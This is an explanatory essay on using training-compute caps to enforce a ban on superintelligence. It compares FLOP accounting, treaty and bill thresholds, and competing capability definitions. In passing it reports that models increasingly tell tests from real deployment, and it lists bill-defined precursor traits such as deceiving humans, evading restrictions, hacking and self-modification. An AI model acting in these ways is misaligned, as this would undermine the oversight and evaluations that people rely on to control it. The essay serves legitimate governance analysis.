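# Compute caps as a way to enforce a ban on superintelligence

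## What a superintelligence ban forbids and what training compute measures

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Several proposals would use a cap to enforce a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban forbids creating a system with certain capabilities, and the cap limits training compute as a proxy for those capabilities, because officials can measure and restrict it. How well this works depends on how closely compute and capability track each other, and on how the drafters handle cases where they don't.

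### The demand for a prohibition

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. The institute released it on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" for it. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

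The one-sentence demand includes conditions for lifting the prohibition but no method for detecting a breach. Descriptions of what is prohibited also differ. A context paragraph above the statement describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, uses a lower threshold, AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at programming, mathematics and persuasion but failed at many other tasks might meet the second description but not the first.

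Signatories also differ on what kind of rule they are asking for. Hardin quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell reads it as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. On that reading, the prohibition is closer to a licensing condition that nobody can yet meet.

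*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The version published at a 2026 conference presents the treaty as an example of what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice. The treaty aims to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, but its operative rule is a limit on the scale of training, set at 10^24 operations.

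### How developers train and run a model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network. Training adjusts these numbers until the network produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages, two of which change the parameters.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the model a very large and varied body of data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pre-training takes weeks or months and, at the largest developers, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond helpfully or appropriately.

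Post-training refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the training software rewards the desirable ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or, where answers can be checked automatically, as in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct.

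Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Chips run each request through the network without changing its parameters. The amount of computation per answer has grown because "reasoning" models write long chains of intermediate steps before they respond. Bengio and colleagues report that for most of the past decade, advances came largely from bigger training runs. Since the start of 2025, a growing share has come from post-training and extra computation during inference, although bigger pre-training runs still help.

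### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to set a model's parameters. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

A similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, stands for operations per second and measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with NVIDIA's A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A hundred of them running for a week perform the same total as one running for a hundred weeks. A cap on training compute limits that total, so using fewer chips for longer doesn't increase a developer's allowance.

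Nobody counts the operations one by one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out the usual shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters used to process each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token during training. In the forward pass, the model computes its prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the software calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four.

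DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose makers published the necessary figures, makes a convenient example. DeepSeek (2024) gives a pre-training set of 14.8 trillion tokens and a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The gap between those two counts comes from the design. In a "mixture of experts", the software routes each token through a small part of the network and leaves the rest idle. Only the active parameters do arithmetic, so only they belong in the formula:

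6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get about 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues checked how much this matters for Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a more detailed calculation.

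The second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the fraction of peak speed they achieved. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, an export version of NVIDIA's H100 with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. Spreading 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over those hours gives about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Erben and colleagues put the H100's peak near 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and the peak is roughly double for 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the arithmetic. The chips therefore ran at about a third of the 16-bit peak, well inside the 20 to 60 percent that is normal for language models, but at about 17 percent of the 8-bit peak, slightly below that range. An inspector who had only the chip records would need to know the number format and the fraction of peak achieved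 before converting hours into FLOP.

Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 published estimates. That difference is small compared with the tenfold steps in which lawmakers have so far set compute thresholds. It is a bigger problem for a ban, because a training run planned to fall just below the limit could be above or below it depending on the method.

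DeepSeek's accounts also show that compute was divided unevenly between the training stages. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, including 119,000 for a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts and 5,000, about 0.2 percent, for post-training. These figures exclude earlier research and trial runs. Post-training takes a larger share in some later models. Erben and colleagues estimate its share at roughly 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

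Improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capability far out of proportion to their share of compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can be equivalent to a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, extra training raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard test of school mathematics from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent of the compute already used to train it. FLOP measure how much arithmetic a developer did, and two models with nearly the same total can differ greatly in capability.

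### Why a ban on an outcome regulates an input

Given this looseness, the obvious alternative is to write the law in terms of capability instead of compute. In a post explaining the limits in its treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team wrote that it would ideally place thresholds directly on what an AI can do. But testers can find out what a model can do only once it exists, and if it turns out to be superintelligent, the ban has already failed. The team adds that a dangerous system, once created, may be impossible to contain. Regulators can test most finished products and keep unsafe ones off the market, but this assumes that the product will stay in the laboratory during testing.

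Compute is different because a developer has to plan it. Chips cost a great deal, and nobody commits thousands of them for months without working out how large the run will be. Erben and colleagues, who were advising on when companies should notify the European Commission of large models, list what a developer typically knows at each point:

| Point in development | Timing | What the developer knows |
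|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate parameter count, maximum compute available |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and settings |
| Commitment of resources | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and chips |
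| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | Final compute, with certainty |

They recommend notification at the fourth point, when the estimate is good and the developer has not yet used most of the compute. They call the end of training "too late for preventive governance". But they concede that a notice at the fourth point is of limited use for assessing risk, because there is no model to assess yet. An official who receives the notice can refuse permission for the run, but must do so without knowing what the run would have produced.

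If planned compute reliably predicted a model's capability, a ban could apply to the predicted capability. Researchers do have "scaling laws", which relate pre-training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Companies use them to project a big model's performance from small experiments. The MIRI team gives two reasons why these laws are not enough to forecast capability reliably. First, loss does not directly measure real-world abilities, and the scores on standard tests usually used to relate the two are an unreliable guide. Second, the laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both keep improving, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year. Consistent with this, Erben and colleagues find in test data that compute is some guide to average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. A ban on superintelligence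 is partly concerned with single tasks, above all carrying out AI research without human help.

Testing after the fact can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release fail to predict how a system performs in real use. New capabilities sometimes appear without warning, and models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment. A pure outcome ban would therefore rest on a measurement that comes late and may be wrong. The case for using training compute instead is that officials can get the number early and check it from outside. How accurately it measures danger is a separate question, and the MIRI team acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence.

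Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds, but for a more limited purpose than enforcing a ban. They regard compute as a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and recommend it as an initial filter. Regulators should examine models above the threshold more closely and then decide which safeguards they need. The European Union's AI Act works broadly in this way, with duties to notify, test and report for models above 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler do allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that regulators can withdraw them if they turn out to be unnecessary. A cap makes that condition hard to meet. Under a filter, tests on the trained model can show that the worry was misplaced, but a cap prevents the model from being trained, so evidence that the limit was too strict has to come from somewhere else.

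A law that uses a compute cap to ban superintelligence must define the forbidden system, set the cap, and specify what happens when the two conflict. Someone has to choose the first limit and then lower it as algorithms improve, and the drafters may also decide to restrict research on algorithms. The law needs rules for counting compute when models are built from other models and when a model is running. Inspectors must be able to check compliance, which affects how low the cap can go. The law must also specify the legal consequences of meeting or exceeding the limit, who may change the cap, and when it ends.

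## The proposals that join a ban to a compute cap

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several plans that combine a ban on superintelligence with a limit on compute. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than three times the lowest limit and about a three-hundredth of the highest.

Each design has more than one compute threshold. Below the cap there is usually a band of smaller training runs that developers must report or get permission for. The designs differ in who gives that permission and who can change the thresholds.

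### Caps below the existing frontier

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early proposal in the form of a complete draft treaty. It sets a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, above which states would prohibit AI systems for both civilian and military use. Between a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and the moratorium threshold, developers would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence directly, regardless of how much compute they took to build.

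According to the summary at the front of the treaty, the thresholds "will need to be lowered over time". The articles require member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, and they state that dangerous systems will take less compute as algorithms improve, but they set no rate or formula for the reduction. An international agency would later take over the adjustments, but the treaty's members only promise to negotiate its creation in good faith.

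*Taking control* (2023), a plan published a month earlier, proposes that the United States and the United Kingdom lead the way to a global cap by adopting national ones. The first country to adopt a cap would draft a treaty, and a multinational body called MAGIC would eventually enforce the cap worldwide. Member states would discuss changes to the threshold at least once a year.

Scher and colleagues, at MIRI, also set their prohibition at 10^24 FLOP, but they specify the rules below it much more fully. Their proposed 2025 treaty would bar each state from developing superintelligence by any means, and from permitting activities that materially advance toward it. They want to halt progress before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research, because superintelligence might soon follow.

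Developers could train models with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking anyone. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government concerned would have to notify the treaty's technical staff beforehand, give them supervised access to the training code and data, and estimate the total compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would then both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. During training, the technical staff could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if they saw worrying capabilities. Officials could authorize exceptions to the 10^24 limit for work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

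A further limit, 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training, because a ban on new models would still let developers modify existing ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The parameters of many of these models are public, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them. Governments can still stop large modifications, because those take a lot of chips.

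The 2023 treaty was stricter about existing models. It covers possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them, and it has no exception for older ones. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the institute's own treaty, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP was OpenAI's GPT-4. Under the 2023 treaty, users would have had to give up GPT-4, which had been on the market for eight months when Miotti published.

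The United States and China initially control the MIRI system through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes new limits, and each council member can veto its actions. The treaty provides for lowering the cap but sets no timetable. The technical body can adjust the limits after testing models trained in the monitored band to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. The treaty also restricts research on more efficient algorithms, which should reduce how often the cap has to be lowered.

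MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. Its summary describes a route in which the United States and China first track their own AI hardware and exchange limited information, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each can verify.

*The Closing Window* (2026) borrows the same combination of a training cap, monitored chips and restricted research, but focuses on preserving governments' ability to impose these measures if they come to believe that further development poses unacceptable risks.

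### Caps with room above the frontier

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) proposes a much higher cap in its chapter "How to not build AGI". Countries that host AI systems would limit the total compute that goes into any model output to 10^27 FLOP, and a running system's speed to 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Companies would have to report a model's compute to a regulator once it reached 10^25 FLOP.

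The caps are meant to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence. Aguirre deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that combines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence, mainly by other means. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* sort AI systems into five risk tiers, with AGI in the fourth. A developer may train AGI if a national authority first approves the safety plan, and may release it after guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level. Strict liability for damage gives companies a further reason to hold back. The top tier covers models that exceed either compute limit, which nobody may train or release until an international agreement lifts the cap.

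The plan can start with the United States alone:

1. The executive branch asks every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses chips made there to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It tells other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't take similar steps.
2. Within about a year, companies must register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chipmakers must add controls to their hardware.
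3. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip manufacturing negotiate an agreement and create an agency along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.
4. The agency agrees on limits with the member states, and those limits become law in each of them.

The agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that seemed safe. Aguirre gives a provable guarantee of safety as an example of sufficient evidence for raising it.

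*A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and co-authors, sets the same ceiling of 10^27 FLOP but with tighter central control. Aguirre endorses the plan and says it would send all frontier AI development through a single international entity, with categorical prohibitions instead of the graduated ones in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre also expects it to need more political will. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the plan sets a prohibition above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s and requires licensing from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s. Modifying a model to make it more capable requires a separate license, with no compute threshold.

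A policy briefing from ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, also uses the lower figure. It proposes three kinds of license, including a training license for models above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to submit detailed plans for reducing the risks.

### A pause with no fixed number

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button, a temporary halt to training above some threshold, to prevent "uncontrollably powerful" AI. Most of the paper is about how to enforce a halt, through controls in the chips, records of who owns them, and limits on their production and export. National regulators would do much of the enforcement, alongside an international body like those that oversee the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

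The paper doesn't specify a threshold, but it explains how to revise one. A panel of experts would meet regularly, and regulators would have the power to act on its advice quickly. The panel could use broad capability tests as a guide. If a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute, that would be a reason to adjust the threshold.

### The limits side by side

Koopmanschap and Barten went through eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found compute thresholds in only four. The other four concentrate on verification. With the 2023 treaty added, and two entries changed to match the original texts, their list looks like this:

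| Proposal | Prohibition above | Lower tier | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | Regulation from 10^21 FLOP | Member states, later an international agency |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for post-training | Reporting, approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP | Council of the United States and China, with a technical body |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | Registration from 10^25 FLOP; extra hardware checks from 10^18 FLOP/s | US agencies, later an international agency |
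| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s | Licensing from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | International institutions and a single frontier developer |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | Open; 10^25 FLOP appears as an example | None specified | National regulators and an international body |

The first change concerns the Pause Button paper, for which Koopmanschap and Barten enter 10^25 FLOP as the strict limit. In the original, this number is an example of the ceilings that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny", which is much weaker than a prohibition. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the group may well have intended 10^25 as the limit, but the 2025 text doesn't set it as one.

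The other change is that Koopmanschap and Barten class Aguirre's lower tier as licensing, whereas Aguirre asks only for registration and reports at 10^25 FLOP. Licenses depend on a system's capabilities, so a small but highly capable model could need one and a large, weak model might not. Separately, chip clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing.

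MIRI's treaty requires owners to keep any cluster faster than 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) in a monitored facility, but it sets no general speed limit. This threshold is less than one-sixtieth of the speed at which Aguirre's extra checks begin.

Two proposals with the same numerical cap may still set different limits, because they count operations differently. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rule for converting the 16-bit and 8-bit operations that developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues count either every operation in the format used or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve the total by switching to 8-bit numbers. Aguirre sketches a counting method and leaves the formal standard to bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

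### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in just under three hours and 10^27 FLOP in about four months. This assumes, as Scher and colleagues do, that an H100 can train with 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed.

MIRI set its cap low because it wants general AI capabilities to stop advancing. Under the cap, a developer couldn't repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 or Openai's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. Setting the cap below the compute used to train existing models also leaves some margin for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large vessels. They accept that their proposed treaty would have serious drawbacks, since the world would forgo useful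 AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and the industry and financial markets would suffer losses.

Aguirre's cap was higher than the training compute of any AI system that existed when the essay appeared. Companies could therefore go on building bigger models for a while, subject to the liability rules and safety tiers. The cap is a backstop in case those fail. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and that, unless it is quite low, it probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. A cap this high relies heavily on the regulators who review safety cases, because it won't stop a dangerous system trained with 10^26 FLOP if they wrongly approve it.

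In return, Aguirre gets a rule that is easier to introduce. It would constrain a handful of large companies, and none of them would have to stop anything they had already been doing when it took effect. But the margin between the frontier and the cap shrinks quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that the compute used for top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. At that pace, developers would use up a tenfold margin in about eighteen months. The cap would then start to constrain companies that may already have bought the hardware to exceed it.

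Miotti has supported both a 2023 treaty that would have outlawed a model of GPT-4's size and *A Narrow Path*, which would let a developer train one with a license. The prohibition threshold rose by a factor of a thousand in two years, although it was expected to fall under the 2023 treaty. A cap can be that much higher when the proposal relies more on licensing, but it then no longer stops developers at a scale they have already passed, as the earlier cap was meant to.

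### A moratorium on buildings

On March 25, 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, S. 4214. The bill's findings quote the demand for a prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, along with warnings about jobs, surveillance and human extinction. Its operative sections would forbid companies to build new AI data centers or upgrade existing ones, but would not ban any kind of AI system or limit training compute.

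The definition of an "artificial intelligence data center" takes in the buildings and fixed equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. The facility must also meet one of two tests:

- Its operators use it to develop or run AI models "at scale".
- It has a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and its design allows either 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack or liquid cooling of the hardware.

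The bill doesn't define "at scale", so the first test sets no numerical minimum. The second test covers large, densely packed facilities whatever their owners use them for.

A site's power use is only loosely related to the size of the training runs it can complete. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents use about 10 megawatts, so a 20-megawatt site might hold 20,000. Under the earlier assumptions about speed, those chips would complete 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. An existing site of that size could therefore train one model after another that MIRI's treaty would prohibit, and the bill would only stop the owner from upgrading the site. Over several years, a freeze on construction would limit the largest training runs because companies would have only their existing sites, though they could still devote more of those chips to a single model.

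The moratorium lasts until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly terminate it. Several conditions are about the economy and the local effects of data centers: policies against job losses, a share of the industry's wealth for the public, no increase in electricity bills, consent from the affected communities and union jobs. The condition closest to the superintelligence statement requires federal approval of AI products before release, partly to ensure that they don't threaten "the future of humanity". That review would come after training, so a company with enough existing hardware could build a superintelligent system and use it internally without submitting a product for approval.

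The bill's reporting rules have the same focus. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each data center, covering eleven subjects, including water, energy, noise, emissions and wages, but not the size of the training runs inside. The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for other large-scale training and deployment, to any country without comparable laws.

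## Where the ban and the cap disagree

On September 3, 2026, six months after his data center bill, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They introduced it on September 23 as S. 5493. Unlike the data center bill, it would ban a kind of AI system. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the development of "advanced AI" and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Like MIRI's treaty, it describes a forbidden system and sets a compute threshold, but the two texts describe different systems and use their thresholds for different purposes.

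### Competing definitions of superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An AI could outperform every accountant, chemist and chess player without meeting this definition.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar from September 3, sets out two tests, and a system that met either one would be illegal. The first covers AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

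The text they introduced three weeks later makes the first test harder to meet. A system now has to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) likewise describes a system that "exceeds" human ability. The second test now includes the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

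Dropping the word "match" greatly changes what the ban covers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" generally means AI that would surpass even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. The September 3 wording would have banned both. The table applies each definition to an imaginary AI that equals people at most tasks and exceeds them at few.

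| Text | Forbidden system | Does it cover an AI that equals people at most tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, context paragraph | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Only if it could also do that |
| Sanders–Casar summary, September 3 | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Yes |
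| Sanders–Casar bill, September 23 | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Not under the first test |
| Same bill, clause on precursors | Has any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Probably, if AI research is one of the tasks |

Sanders and Casar also don't specify in their summary whether the human standard is the performance of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person in the field. An AI might meet the first standard in most fields years before it met the last.

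Their summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. Otherwise, a developer could keep a model legal by leaving out the last stage of training. This wording means inspectors have to judge what a model could become. Post-training can take so little compute that an easy modification might barely change the FLOP count.

Nobody can run the destruction test. A tester can check whether an AI writes working code or passes a medical exam, but can only infer whether it could destroy humanity, using narrower results such as its skill at hacking or biology. The answer also depends on how well people defend their networks and laboratories, so the same model could meet the definition one year and not the next.

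*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues on legal grounds against bans that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. Regulation has to act before the harm, and a vague definition lets companies comply with the wording while defeating the purpose. Other high-stakes fields, such as product liability and export controls, already impose liability for risky precursor states. The post recommends precise thresholds, citing nuclear treaties, which succeeded by banning concrete precursors.

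MIRI's treaty avoids most of this criticism. It treats an unauthorized training run above the limits as an attempt at superintelligence, so officials would rarely have to apply the definition. Sanders and Casar try to solve the problem by banning precursors to superintelligence.

### The ban on precursors

The bill prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call lists three more, which are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. A system with any one of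 these characteristics would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even for internal use.

These precursors aren't clearly defined. An inspector can weigh enriched uranium, but can only forecast whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence. Some of the traits are also very common in mild forms. For example, a poker program that bluffs well deceives humans. A court presumably wouldn't treat that program as a step toward superintelligence, but would still have to decide how much deception is too much.

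Schlangen describes the clause as having no compute minimum. It also covers possession, which MIRI's treaty avoids by leaving people free to use existing models. Under the bill, a person could break the law by having a copy of a publicly available model with one of the six traits.

### What the bill uses compute for

The September 3 summary contains no compute figure, but Stan reports that a longer section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. Work on such systems would stop at once and could resume when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

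The threshold is ten times MIRI's cap and a hundredth of Aguirre's. During the pause, a company could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 but not that of Llama 3.1 405B, which used about four times as much compute as the threshold allows.

MIRI's treaty relies mainly on its FLOP limit for day-to-day enforcement, rather than on its definition of superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill's permanent ban on superintelligence doesn't depend on compute. The bill uses its FLOP figure to define a temporary pause and then to determine which companies need charters. Once the pause ended, the department could presumably approve a training run of any size, and the ban would depend on its officials' judgment of what the system could do.

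### The four cases

A capability ban and a compute cap together divide models into four kinds. In the table below, "dangerous" means a model meets MIRI's definition of superintelligence, and "harmless" means only that it doesn't. "Over" and "under" refer to MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. The examples are imaginary.

| Case | Example | Treaty by Scher and colleagues | *Keep the Future Human* | Sanders–Casar bill |
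|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over and dangerous | A general-purpose agent trained with 5 × 10^27 FLOP that could destroy humanity | Prohibited before training | Prohibited before training | Paused before training, and permanently illegal |
| Over and harmless | A driving model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of road data (1.2 × 10^24 FLOP) | Prohibited unless officials authorize an exception | Below the cap and the reporting level | Below the pause threshold |
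| Under and harmless | A speech recognizer with 1 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens (6 × 10^21 FLOP) | Allowed without notice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Under and dangerous | An agent as capable as the first, trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP using far better algorithms | Illegal; inspectors must approve the run beforehand and can pause it | Below the reporting level, but its capabilities would require a license | Illegal, but the pause doesn't apply |

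A low cap would block narrow systems such as the driving model unless they were exempt. Scher and colleagues provide for exceptions in fields such as self-driving vehicles and medicine, but someone has to decide before training whether a model will stay narrow. For a driving model, the training data largely settle the question, because a network trained only on road scenes won't learn to write software. A medical assistant is harder to judge, because its developer would probably start from a language model trained on text of every kind, and the product would then have general abilities despite its specialized label. Officials would need to look at the training data as well as the stated purpose.

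Some general-purpose models over the cap are also harmless. Nobody seriously suggests that DeepSeek-V3 could destroy humanity, but the treaty would forbid developers from training another model like it.

The last row shows the failure that the scheme exists to prevent. Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but acknowledge that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. Their main protection is the monitored band just below the cap, where inspectors can refuse a run. If someone found a way to train a superintelligence with less than 10^22 FLOP, the developer wouldn't have to notify anyone. The project would be illegal, but officials might learn of it only after the system existed.

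A drafter can reduce one of these errors by moving the cap, but only by making the other more likely. Suppose that stopping a training run costs society a benefit B, that a superintelligence would cause a loss L, and that the run has a probability p of producing one. Stopping the run is worthwhile if

p × L > B, or p > B / L

If the loss from a training run would be a million times its benefit, a one-in-a-million chance of that loss is enough to justify refusing the run. Someone who counts human extinction as the loss will therefore accept many needless refusals, but someone who thinks that chance is practically zero at today's scale will accept few.

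MIRI's treaty errs on the side of stopping harmless models. So did Miotti's 2023 treaty, which made no exceptions for narrow or existing models. Miotti's treaty would also have outlawed the agent in the last row, under its separate ban on superintelligence.

*Keep the Future Human* prefers the opposite error. Its cap of 10^27 FLOP would block few harmless models, but a dangerous model could be trained with far less compute. Aguirre leaves such models to licensing and liability. The rare harmless model above the cap would be blocked until an international agreement lifted the limit. *A Narrow Path* sets the same cap but has stricter licensing below it. The Pause Button paper would leave the threshold to regulators, who would therefore decide which error to risk.

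Sanders and Casar's pause threshold errs toward permission and would not cover the driving model or DeepSeek-V3. To deter people from building a superintelligence below the threshold, they rely on penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. These penalties might not deter a developer who didn't expect the model to be superintelligent. Their clause on precursors errs heavily toward prohibition, but it selects models by their traits, so the harmless models it prohibits may be small ones.

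An earlier U.S. Senate bill, Josh Hawley's S. 2938 (2025), would rely more on testing. The Department of Energy would set up an evaluation program for advanced AI. Developers would have to supply details of a system's training and architecture, and those that deployed a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Evaluators could clear a harmless model that a cap would have stopped, but they could identify a dangerous one only after its developer had built it.

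### The definitions applied to the systems of 2026

The leading general-purpose models of 2026 almost certainly took more compute to train than MIRI's cap allows, since GPT-4 had already passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023. *Keep the Future Human* would let companies continue training such models as long as the total training compute stayed below 10^27 FLOP, though any model that counted as AGI would need an approved safety plan.

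The capability definitions are harder to apply. If one of these models matched people across a broad range of tasks but exceeded them in only a few, it would be illegal under the September 3 wording but not under the first test in the September 23 text. It would meet MIRI's definition only if it could destroy humanity.

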